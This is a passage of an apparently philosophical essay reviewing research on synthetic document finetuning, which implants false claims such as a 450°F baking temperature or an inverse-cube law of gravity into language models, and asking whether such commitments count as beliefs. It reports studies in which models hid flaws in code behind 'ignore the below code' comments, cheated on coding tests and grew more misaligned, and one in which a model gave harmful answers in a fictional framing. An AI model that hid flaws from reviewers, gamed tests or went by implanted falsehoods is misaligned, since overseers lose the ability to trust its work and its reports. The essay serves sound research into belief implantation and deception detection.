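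A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. The objection may seem stronger for an agent, because its notes enter the network as text, just as a stranger's message does. But the agent can treat the two differently. If it acts on its own notes immediately and checks what strangers tell it, the notes work like Otto's. An agent that looks up every address again before using it is treating its notes more like a reference that might be out of date.

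Suppose somebody secretly changes Otto's entry to 12th Street. He will go to the wrong place. If access and trust are enough for belief, he believes the museum is on 12th Street. If he must also have accepted the entry in the past, he doesn't believe it, although he will act as if he does. An agent is in the same position when an attacker or a developer rewrites its file.

The agent can still catch this change more easily than an edit to its weights. It can read the altered sentence beside its other notes, notice that the nearest station it has recorded is on 53rd Street, and look up the address. An edit to the weights leaves no sentence to reread and no record of where the new address came from, so the agent can notice the mistake only if the address conflicts with something else it has stored or later learns.

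## What training on synthetic documents does to a model's commitments

Directly editing a model's weights can change one answer without changing the model's answers about related facts. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is closer to how the model originally learned its facts. Developers train the model on thousands of machine-written documents that presuppose a chosen claim, so the training data covers the claim and its consequences in many contexts.

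Safety researchers usually write the synthetic documents, and the claim they implant is usually false. For example, they may want to see what a model does when it accepts the claim that nobody is monitoring it, or to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless mistakes. These uses mostly depend on how thoroughly the model takes up the claim, and much of the research is therefore about how to measure that.

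### How the method works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, introduced the method, adapting a way of generating documents from two earlier safety projects. One of their false claims, which later studies reused, was that cakes should bake at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method, which in their version has five steps:

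1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and plan many documents of each kind.
3. Have it write the documents, then revise them to remove contradictions and obvious slips, such as "[Name Here]" where a name should be.
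4. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the model to predict the next token in all this text, as in pretraining.

Hase and colleagues pointed out that editing a single claim into a model leaves open what else should change. For example, the claim that gravity weakens faster with distance doesn't determine whether a year would still be the same length. The description in the first step partly addresses this problem because it can include the answer, which all the documents then use.

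The web pages in the fourth step keep the model from constantly bringing up the claim. For example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for the disease ALS might mention the drug to someone who had asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues also put the same short tag before every synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag. The model then tended to bring up the subject only when the tag appeared, but still gave the false answer when asked. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than an untrained model did.

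### Belief depth

Wang and colleagues used "belief" loosely, to mean "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". Slocum and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation. Belief depth measures only the resemblance between implanted and ordinary commitments, so someone who thinks that language models believe nothing can still accept the measurements.

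In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has learned |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
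| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on a closer look |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

(Gravity in fact follows an inverse-square law. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, whereas an inverse-cube law would cut it to an eighth.) Wang and colleagues had classed the cake claim as egregious too.

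For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) and 40,000 web pages. Slocum and colleagues compared the result with two methods that take less compute. The first was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 prompts that made the claim as convincing as possible, then used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent editing method of the same general kind as ROME, for which they broke the description of the false world into single-sentence edits.

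### Using the claim unprompted

The tests of generality check whether a model uses the claim when nobody has asked about it. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The claim affects the estimate only indirectly, because baking temperature affects how long ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the facts, and the researchers excluded answers that could fit either.

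Models trained on synthetic documents used most of the claims consistently, though they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks. The claim about gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompted models also did well, but edited models did badly, often picking up one aspect of a claim without the rest.

Prompting can make a model apply a claim across many tasks, so generality alone does not establish depth. Someone told to suppose that cakes bake at 450°F can write code for an oven on that assumption without accepting the claim.

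The variety of the documents seems to explain the difference between SDF and narrower training. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse on the indirect tests. Models trained on varied documents written only in English also gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

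### Defending the claim under pressure

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by challenging the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They gave it a passage that presupposed the claim and asked what was wrong with it. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

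Models prompted with a claim often gave it up. Models trained with SDF kept to most of the claims, and in the debates they often tried to change their opponent's mind with details from the invented world. The egregious claims were the least robust.

The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had already seen this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the inverse-cube law in problems but chose the correct law when shown descriptions of both worlds. They found a similar inconsistency with the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". A model instructed to hide flaws in its code sometimes added such comments, which would make sense if the claim were true. Yet it almost always judged the claim false when it compared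 the two worlds.

Averaging over tests would hide cases like these, because a middling score may mean either that a model is unsure of a claim in every situation or that it treats the claim as true in some situations and false in others.

Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and made it reason for longer by four methods, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. They also instructed it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of the methods consistently weakened the claims, and the model's position changed partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one transcript about cakes, the reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F, but the answer was still the implanted 450°F.

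Qwen's failure to find the right temperature by reasoning longer is a little more surprising than the same failure would be in a person who had read only false cookbooks, because its pretraining data presumably included plenty of real recipes and it recalled what they recommend. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason on tasks that rarely reward questioning what they already take to be settled. The test was also limited, because the model only repeated itself beyond about 1,200 tokens. Models that reason more productively, or that can look things up, might do better.

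### What probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also checked how the models represented the claims internally. They trained truth probes on 200 statements of general knowledge and applied them to pairs such as "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F". They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. After SDF, the probes reversed the pairs in this way at a high rate for most claims outside the egregious grade.

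It also happened at a high rate in prompted models, even though they often abandoned the same claims when challenged. So passing this test does not show that a commitment is robust. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a truth direction can reverse during a conversation, and it suggests that a standard probe may detect what a model is treating as true for the moment.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They included the true claims because synthetic documents may leave traces of their own, and a probe could otherwise pick out the false claims by detecting which claims had come from synthetic documents. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects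 and tested it on the one left out.

These *adversarial probes* detected most of the false claims, but they missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the missed claims, the researchers could find no single linear direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from what the model had learned normally.

Both outcomes of this test are hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues examined an adversarial probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model represents some implanted claims as suppositions. But the probe also relied on features for how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained far more words like "surprising" than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected a leftover association with surprise rather than disbelief. When a probe fails,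 the result is impressive only if the implanted claim contradicts something the model has learned. A false report about events after the training data ends does not, so it isn't very surprising that the model stores it like any other news.

### Sources that should have raised suspicion

The source of a claim seems to matter very little in SDF, although models in training may sometimes learn more from reliable sources. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to feature famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models adopted the claims equally well each time. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. The effect depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with the description of the false world.

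The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also specified which parts were false. The notices weakened the effect of training only for the egregious claims. When asked directly, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but either it didn't use that ability during training or using it made no difference.

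Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false claims from taking hold when they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered as if it had never been trained on the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. This is some evidence that ordinary SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, since its effects appear without any such instruction.

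How well a claim takes hold also depends heavily on how plausible the model found it before training. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the 24 claims took hold. The more plausible claims usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while egregious ones took hold better with even more. Across several model families, with sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models took up the claims at least as well as smaller ones.

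### Neighbouring claims

A person who came to think that a new dwarf planet had been discovered would also think it more likely that schools had updated their science lessons. The blog post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a test of whether SDF has similar effects. The experiment used probes on two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, after training on three egregious claims: the cake claim, a claim about a new dwarf planet, and a claim that the answers to sums depend on where one is in the world. For each claim, there were 20 related statements that it should make more likely and 20 negations of them. The table shows how much the probe's average probability changed.

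| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sums | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Sums | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, related statements became more likely every time, but some unrelated statements also shifted. In the 8B model, unrelated statements mostly didn't shift, but related ones moved clearly in the right direction only for the claim about sums. After the cake training, the 8B model gave the cake claim a much higher probability, but the probabilities it gave the claim's consequences hardly changed.

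The results for the dwarf planet are hard to use because the probe on the 3B model already gave the false claim a probability of 0.94 before any training. This left little room for the number to rise, and the probe may have been tracking how plausible the claim was.

The training also made plain truths, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, less distinct from plain falsehoods. Before training, the 8B model's probe gave true statements a probability 0.88 higher on average than false ones. After training on the false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes the drop to the false content, but training on mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so false content may be only one of several causes. Training on two other sets of harmless text left the gap unchanged.

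*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found narrower effects than Slocum and colleagues did. Training on its documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of models' answers to direct questions about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. The two findings are compatible, because the temperature of an oven has obvious consequences for a program that controls one, while an unfavourable view of the gig economy has much less definite consequences for most tasks.

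### Telling a commitment from a pretence

Prompting did well on several of these tests, which suggests that a model could pass them by acting. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, another blog post, describes an attempt to implant a false claim about honey spoiling in Llama 3.3 70B. It used the four measures that Wang and colleagues had proposed: two multiple-choice tests, a set of open questions, and the hardest, which asks the model to compare the false world with the real one. A model that had only been told to *pretend* that the claim was true scored 100% on all four, well above the model that had been through SDF. The pretending model still scored nearly 100% with added prompts to push it towards the truth.

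Slocum and colleagues also tested an instruction to pretend, but got a different result. Their model did well on direct questions when told to pretend, but badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The studies used different claims and probably different wording. The disagreement also points to a weakness in the test. A model told both to pretend and to answer truthfully has to ignore one of those instructions, so its score may show only which one it followed.

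So a high score on the simpler tests can't rule out pretence. But none of this shows that SDF produces pretence, since a model trained with SDF answers falsely without being told to.

The post also tries a test meant to detect whether a model is only pretending to believe a dangerous falsehood. Developers train models not to help people hurt themselves, so a pretending model should drop the act when the falsehood is about to harm a user, while a model that treated it as true would see no danger. The claim was that bleach makes a good sports drink, and the questions made clear that the user was about to drink some. The results did not match the prediction, but one reader pointed out that the trained model had not learned the claim well. The test is promising, but it assumes that a model never does harm while playing a part. The post also describes a reasoning model, R1, that gave harmful answers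 in a scenario it had identified as fictional in its reasoning.

These problems matter to researchers who build lie detectors, because they need examples of models that believe one thing and assert another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that producing such examples with SDF is harder than it looks, because researchers must test whether a model believes an implanted claim just as they would test for any other belief. The same worries about role-play and sensitivity to context therefore apply.

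### Claims supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat any claim in its prompt as something it already knew. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, and had other models write documents that presupposed each one. In training, each document followed a special tag containing its claim, so the model learned to continue as if the tagged claim were true. They then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A typical question was a request for help with a guide to Canada's capital that took account of the altitude.

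Sutradhar and Roger's main measure was the *belief rate*, the share of answers in which the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. An answer that began "According to the facts provided" counted as a failure even if the rest was consistent with the claim. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

The original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about claims it had not seen in training. The rate was 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Over that range, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. On indirect questions, the model did nearly as well as models trained on a single claim by ordinary SDF, except for claims about events after its training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

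However, the model was easier to argue out of a claim than one trained with ordinary SDF, but harder than one that had only been prompted. In one test, a user asked the model about the claim, asked whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative references contradicted the claim. These results make sense if training gave the model a general habit of going along with the tag but included no documents supporting the particular claim.

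Sutradhar and Roger added a new readout of the model's activations using a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words the activations in a middle layer are pushing the model towards, including words that it never outputs. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in this readout. In the original model, these words were common when the prompt contained a false claim. In the newly trained model, they were about as rare when the claim in the tag was false as when it was true.

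This is helpful evidence, because we might expect a model that was privately rejecting the claim to show signs of it. But it shows only that one kind of sign is missing. A model can suppose something for the sake of argument without constantly representing the word "false", so the lens may not distinguish supposing from accepting.

They also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the tag, which raised the belief rate on several tests. They warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy, since the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from. They expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they know more and are better at noticing conflicts. They tested models only up to 27 billion parameters.

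### What happens in later training

A commitment can also affect what a model learns next. Someone who thinks the rules of a game allow a move learns something different from watching it than someone who thinks it is cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted attitude has this kind of effect.

Jose and Stastny started from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. It can also arise when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks by passing tests without solving the problems. Earlier research had found that the bad behaviour doesn't spread if researchers state in the training prompts that cheating is acceptable there. It is as if cheating no longer teaches the model that it is the kind of system that does bad things. Jose and Stastny asked whether they could use synthetic documents to convey the same message in advance.

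They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as useful because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. Training used about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The attitude passed the behavioural tests of belief depth. The trained model described cheating more favourably than the original did, applied this view to related questions, and maintained it in debates and when instructed to doubt it. It also rated examples of its own cheating more favourably.

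Next, Jose and Stastny trained the model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, until it cheated nearly every time. They measured its misbehaviour in other situations by averaging ten scores, where higher is worse. The four models that had trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents apparently made this misbehaviour worse, whereas a message in the training prompts prevented it, as in the earlier research.

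Luck would rarely produce this result, even with so few models. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into a group of four and a group of five, and only one puts the four highest together. If the documents made no difference, the probability of that division would be 1/126, or about 0.008, the figure Jose and Stastny report. The documents had increased one kind of misbehaviour before the models learned to cheat, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left out that score.

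Their explanation is that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misbehaviour. One of the documents shows how this could happen. It argues that finding exploits has become a basis for trustworthy AI, but it opens with a famous case of an AI system that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of racing, and calls it a warning. A reader is told that cheating is fine now, but is also reminded why people worried about it.

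Synthetic documents can shape later learning in other cases. Jose and Stastny trained another model on 19,000 documents which stated that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how their developer wanted them to behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given different documents could then develop different values from identical later training.

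Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, SDF can create a new association that guides later learning but has trouble overriding an old one. They used one model and one set of coding problems, and they acknowledge that more or better documents might have worked. An attitude to cheating is also quite different from a claim about ovens. The claims that Wang and colleagues implanted survived further training on mathematics, but that training had nothing to do with the claims. Jose and Stastny also acknowledge that the line between creating and overriding an association is not very sharp. Their documents about cheating created a new association too, between cheating and being helpful, and it is not clear why the old one prevailed.

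## Whether an implanted commitment is a belief

After training on documents that say cakes should bake at 450°F, a model recommends that temperature, programs ovens on that assumption and rarely changes its answer when it reasons for longer. Does it believe the claim? Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating the documents for one claim at about $80. If a model's commitments are that easy to replace, perhaps none of them is a belief, including the one about Paris.

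### The cake claim under four theories

An interpretationist looks for the hypothesis that best predicts what the model does. One hypothesis is that it believes cakes bake at 450°F and wants to help the user. Another is that it has only learned to output "450°F" after certain phrases, but that wouldn't explain why the claim also affects its safety rules for commercial bakeries. A third is that it has stored the right temperature and is only pretending to believe the false one. Slocum and colleagues tested for pretence by describing situations in which a false answer would do real harm. A model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than models trained on synthetic documents. But they report this gap for subtle technical falsehoods and invented events, so it may not hold for the cake claim, which contradicts common knowledge.

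David Lewis thought we should attribute to a subject even the errors that we would have made ourselves with its evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein quote this version of the principle of charity, which permits attributing a plain mistake that Davidson's version might seem to rule out. Most people who had read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F would probably make this mistake. An interpretationist should therefore say that the model believes the cake claim, though with less confidence than for claims it found more plausible to begin with.

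For a functionalist, the claim is a belief if it plays the role of one, and it mostly does. The model acquired it from something like testimony, draws conclusions from it and acts on it when a user wants an oven program. It is less clear whether the model revises the claim as it would a belief. When a search tool returned a detailed account of the true facts, trained models gave the false answer much less often, which looks like a response to evidence. Slocum and colleagues also gave the original model a search result that supported the false claim, and for most kinds of claim it abandoned the truth about as readily. So the implanted claim seems to play about as much of the role of a belief as the model's ordinary commitments do. A functionalist who accepts that the model believes Paris is the capital of France has little reason to deny that it believes the implanted claim about cakes.

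The model also meets most of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*, the kind that doesn't require experience. But when the researchers asked trained models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim, probably because the synthetic documents overused words such as "surprising". A baker who thought that everyone used 450°F would not call that belief surprising. The model is a little like a convert who believes something while knowing that most people disagree with her. A dispositionalist can therefore attribute the belief\*, but if the model has no experiences, Schwitzgebel would call this at best an in-between case of belief.

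A representationalist needs more than this. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards apply to a model's whole way of representing truth, so a model can't fail the accuracy standard because of one false claim. They point out that people who control a model's training data can act like Descartes's demon, who deceives someone about everything. For models trained on synthetic data, they suggest it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the data. The cake model is hard to judge even by that standard, because it was presumably also trained on many real recipes.

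The evidence on coherence is mixed. Probes usually classified an implanted claim as true and the corresponding truth as false, as expected if the model had come to believe the claim, but in one small experiment the results for the consequences of the cake claim hardly changed. The training can also affect things unrelated to the claim. Sutradhar and Roger measured how much more probability a model gave to "real" for 24 real things than for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Ordinary SDF on a single claim reduced this difference, whereas people who acquire one false belief do not usually become worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning held up.

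The implanted claim does better on uniformity, since the probes used to detect it were trained on general knowledge, not baking. Use is the hardest of the four criteria to establish. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. The equivalent test would push the cake claim towards falsity and check whether the oven program went back to 350°F.

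Without such a test, the best evidence is indirect. Sutradhar and Roger studied a model trained on one false claim. They found signs of words like "false" in its activations when it dealt with other falsehoods, but not when it dealt with that claim. This makes it reasonable to think the model has an inner state that marks the claim as true. We don't yet know whether that state guides what the model does with ovens, so a representationalist should suspend judgment.

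### Swampman and the right kind of history

On teleosemantic theories, a state's content also depends on its history. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree beside him in a swamp. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes articles about interpretation. Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He argued that it can't recognise his friends because it has never met them, and that nothing in its past connects its word "house" with houses.

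A teleosemantic theorist should agree, because nothing has selected Swampman's states for anything. Schwitzgebel disagrees. He thinks history matters only if a system needs it to have the right dispositions.

The equivalent for a language model would be a hardware fault that happened to give a network the same weights as the cake model. In the actual cake model, training changed the weights in particular ways because those changes helped it predict the documents, which is a kind of selection. But the documents would have been the same whatever temperature suited cakes, so training can't have selected the new state for tracking that temperature. Dretske's account has a similar result, because at the end of the learning period the state carried information about which claim the developers had chosen and none about baking. If this is right, the state is about a set of documents, and the model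 has no false belief about cakes.

That reasoning would rule out too many human beliefs. A child who hears from a prankster that cakes bake at 450°F would also have ended up in the same state whatever the truth was, and she plainly has a false belief about cakes. Ruth Millikan's discussion of honeybees suggests a better answer. A bee's dance shows other bees where to find food. Its angle corresponds to direction and its length to distance. Even a dance that no bee has performed before represents a place, and is wrong if there is no food there, because selection shaped the general system for matching dances to places.

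Pretraining may likewise have given the model a general system for storing facts about cakes, ovens and temperatures. The implanted claim would then be a new, mistaken product of an old system, and it would be about cakes. This assumes that pretraining selected the system for recording facts and not just for recording what people write, which the earlier discussion of content left unsettled. SDF gives the implanted claim enough history to have content if that assumption is true, but otherwise the commitment about Paris lacks the necessary history too.

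### When a model treats a claim as both true and false

The inverse-cube law of gravity is a harder case than the cake claim because the trained model used the law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. There are at least three ways to describe this behaviour.

The simplest interpretation is that the model doesn't believe the implanted law. It has learned to use a formula in exercises, and its criticism of the law shows either that it believes the ordinary inverse-square law or that it has no belief about the matter.

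On the second reading, the model is an in-between case because it has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but do not pursue a broader version of this idea, on which language models may be so unlike familiar minds that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them.

The third reading is that the model believes the law for some purposes and rejects it for others. Lewis described a mild case of this in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

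Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can benefit even a mind with unlimited processing power. If some of the mind's ways of forming beliefs are automatic and unreliable, fragmentation can keep the resulting beliefs from affecting everything else it thinks. A language model that absorbs whatever its training text contains might benefit in the same way, although nobody designed it to.

Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga describe fragmented minds by listing which information is available for which purpose. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "-mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. Asking whether they "have" the information is less useful than asking what they can do with it. The SDF studies similarly report a separate score for each kind of task.

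More tests could help to decide between the three readings. Suppose someone asks the model how long a year would last on a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the force of gravity is proportional to 1/*r*ⁿ, the time *T* that a planet takes to complete a circular orbit follows the rule

T ∝ r^((n + 1)/2).

The answer is 4^(3/2) = 8 Earth years under the inverse-square law, where *n* is 2, and 4² = 16 under the inverse-cube law, where *n* is 3. A model that had memorised only the new formula for force might still answer 8, because 8 follows from a familiar rule about planets. A model with a coherent fragment built around the inverse-cube law should answer 16.

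| Test | No belief in the law | In-between | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set problems that need the law but don't resemble the documents | Usually answers as if the law were false | Answers vary | Uses the law whenever the task is to calculate |
| Show the model its calculation beside its criticism, then set another problem | May admit the error, but the habit soon returns | May waver | Settles on one law and keeps to it |
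| Try to predict which law it will use in a new task | Depends on similarity to the training text | Hard to predict | Depends on the purpose of the task |

The second column is the least definite because "in-between" covers many patterns of behaviour. It applies when the other two columns predict behaviour badly, so a critic may fairly object that it is hard to refute.

An existing experiment comes close to the second test. Slocum and colleagues asked trained models to criticise one of their own answers and then answer the question again. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, the second answer was false much less often. In some cases the effect was stronger when they told the model that a different model had written the first answer. Lewis's beliefs changed in much the same way when he put them side by side. But a model that was just going along with a user who had hinted at a mistake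 would also change its answer. Slocum and colleagues also didn't give the models another problem afterwards to see whether the correction lasted.

Fragmentation currently seems the best reading of the gravity case. Whether the model uses the implanted law depends on the kind of task, and the law's influence extends beyond formula exercises to the model's estimate of how easily astronomers find planets around other stars. The fragment probably doesn't include all of the law's consequences. Under a real inverse-cube law, the slightest disturbance would send a planet into the Sun or off into space, so a model that worked through the consequences would have trouble explaining why the Earth still orbits the Sun.

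### The argument from easy rewriting

A sceptic may think that these verdicts miss what is most striking about SDF, which is that it works. The argument goes like this:

1. A believer holds her beliefs for reasons, in the sense that what she takes as evidence for a belief helps to explain why she has it.
2. Anyone who controls a model's training text can replace its stored commitments, whether or not there is good reason for the change.
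3. If someone else can replace a state in this way, its owner does not hold it for reasons.
4. Therefore, a model's stored commitments are not beliefs.

Helton's argument against calling a commitment a belief was that the model couldn't change it, while this argument is that other people can change it so easily. This argument applies to true commitments as much as false ones, since the model would have treated Lyon as the capital of France if enough of the text had described it that way.

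False memories in humans are a problem for the third premise. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhoods and told them that a relative had supplied them all. One account, about getting lost in a shopping centre, was made up. About a quarter of the participants came to remember it at least partly, and some added details of their own. A larger replication in 2023 found a rate of about a third. Nobody concludes that the people who remembered the event didn't really believe they had been lost.

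Upbringing can have the same effect on a larger scale. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He had chosen Oxford over Harvard, and thought he would probably have rejected the distinction too if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because he did believe in the distinction.

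Propaganda is a closer comparison, because someone deliberately controls the text. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 1996 and 2006 surveys of Germans and found that committed antisemites were two to three times as common among those who had grown up under the Nazi regime as in the population as a whole. The regime had controlled what these people read at school and heard on the radio, and the antisemitism it instilled in them was a belief.

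The sceptic can reply that all these people had reasons, even if they were bad ones. Loftus and Pickrell's participants trusted their relatives, and children have reason to trust their teachers. Whoever deceived them did so by giving them false evidence. This is a good reply, but it implies that someone can replace a person's beliefs at will by controlling her evidence, which makes the third premise false as it stands. The reply is also compatible with SDF working in the same way, by giving the model thousands of pieces of false evidence. The sceptic therefore has to show that training text isn't evidence *for the model*.

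### Whether a model treats its training text as evidence

Implausible claims were harder to implant in language models, which suggests that an implanted commitment does count as a belief, since a reasonable person also demands more evidence for a more surprising claim. Kathy Pezdek and her colleagues found something similar in 1997 when they tried to implant two false memories in 20 people, one of getting lost while shopping and one of having an enema. Three people remembered getting lost, but none remembered the enema. Nazi propaganda, too, worked best in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

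But resistance alone doesn't show that a model weighs evidence. A claim to which the model gives a very low probability may just need a larger change to the weights. One participant in the online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a study of how models learn from false statements, notes that models firmly accept many real events that nobody would have expected. Pretraining somehow overcame their implausibility, perhaps because so much else in the text agreed with the reports, whereas the synthetic documents had to compete with everything the model had already learned. If so, whether a model accepts a claim depends on how well the claim fits its other commitments, and this dependence is at least part of having reasons.

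The evidence about sources favours the sceptic. Naming famous institutions made no difference, and labelling the documents as false mattered only for the most implausible claims. *Negation Neglect* reports a more extreme result from training a large Qwen model on documents about fabricated claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal. The model endorsed the claims 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% of the time after training on documents that repeatedly denied them, compared with 92.4% when the documents contained no denials. This happened even when a denial came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Models mostly learned the truth only if the denial was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". They also learned claims labelled as fiction as if they were true.

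A reader who treated those documents as testimony would be very unlikely to conclude that Sheeran had won. The model seems to have learned which names and events go together, but not what the documents asserted. Knowing about the technique doesn't protect a model either. Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF, and their false documents worked just as well afterwards.

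People have a weaker form of the same failing. Repetition makes a falsehood seem truer even to people who know it is false, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Layer of Truth* (2025) compares this effect to its finding that repeated falsehoods in further training can replace a model's representation of a fact while the model's general performance stays about the same. People also forget where they read things. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people articles on subjects such as atomic submarines, attributed either to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to an untrustworthy one, such as *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources were much more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the difference had almost gone.

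These comparisons weaken the sceptic's case but don't defeat it. Hovland and Weiss's readers discounted the *Pravda* article while they remembered its source. During training, models discounted documents labelled as false only when the claim was very implausible, even though they recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked.

Models do respond to sources within a conversation. Slocum and colleagues supplied evidence for or against a claim in the prompt and found that it had more effect when it was presented more authoritatively. It had the least effect in the developer's instructions and the most in web pages that an agent appeared to have found itself. The argument from easy rewriting is therefore stronger against what a model absorbs in training than against what it comes to treat as true in a conversation.

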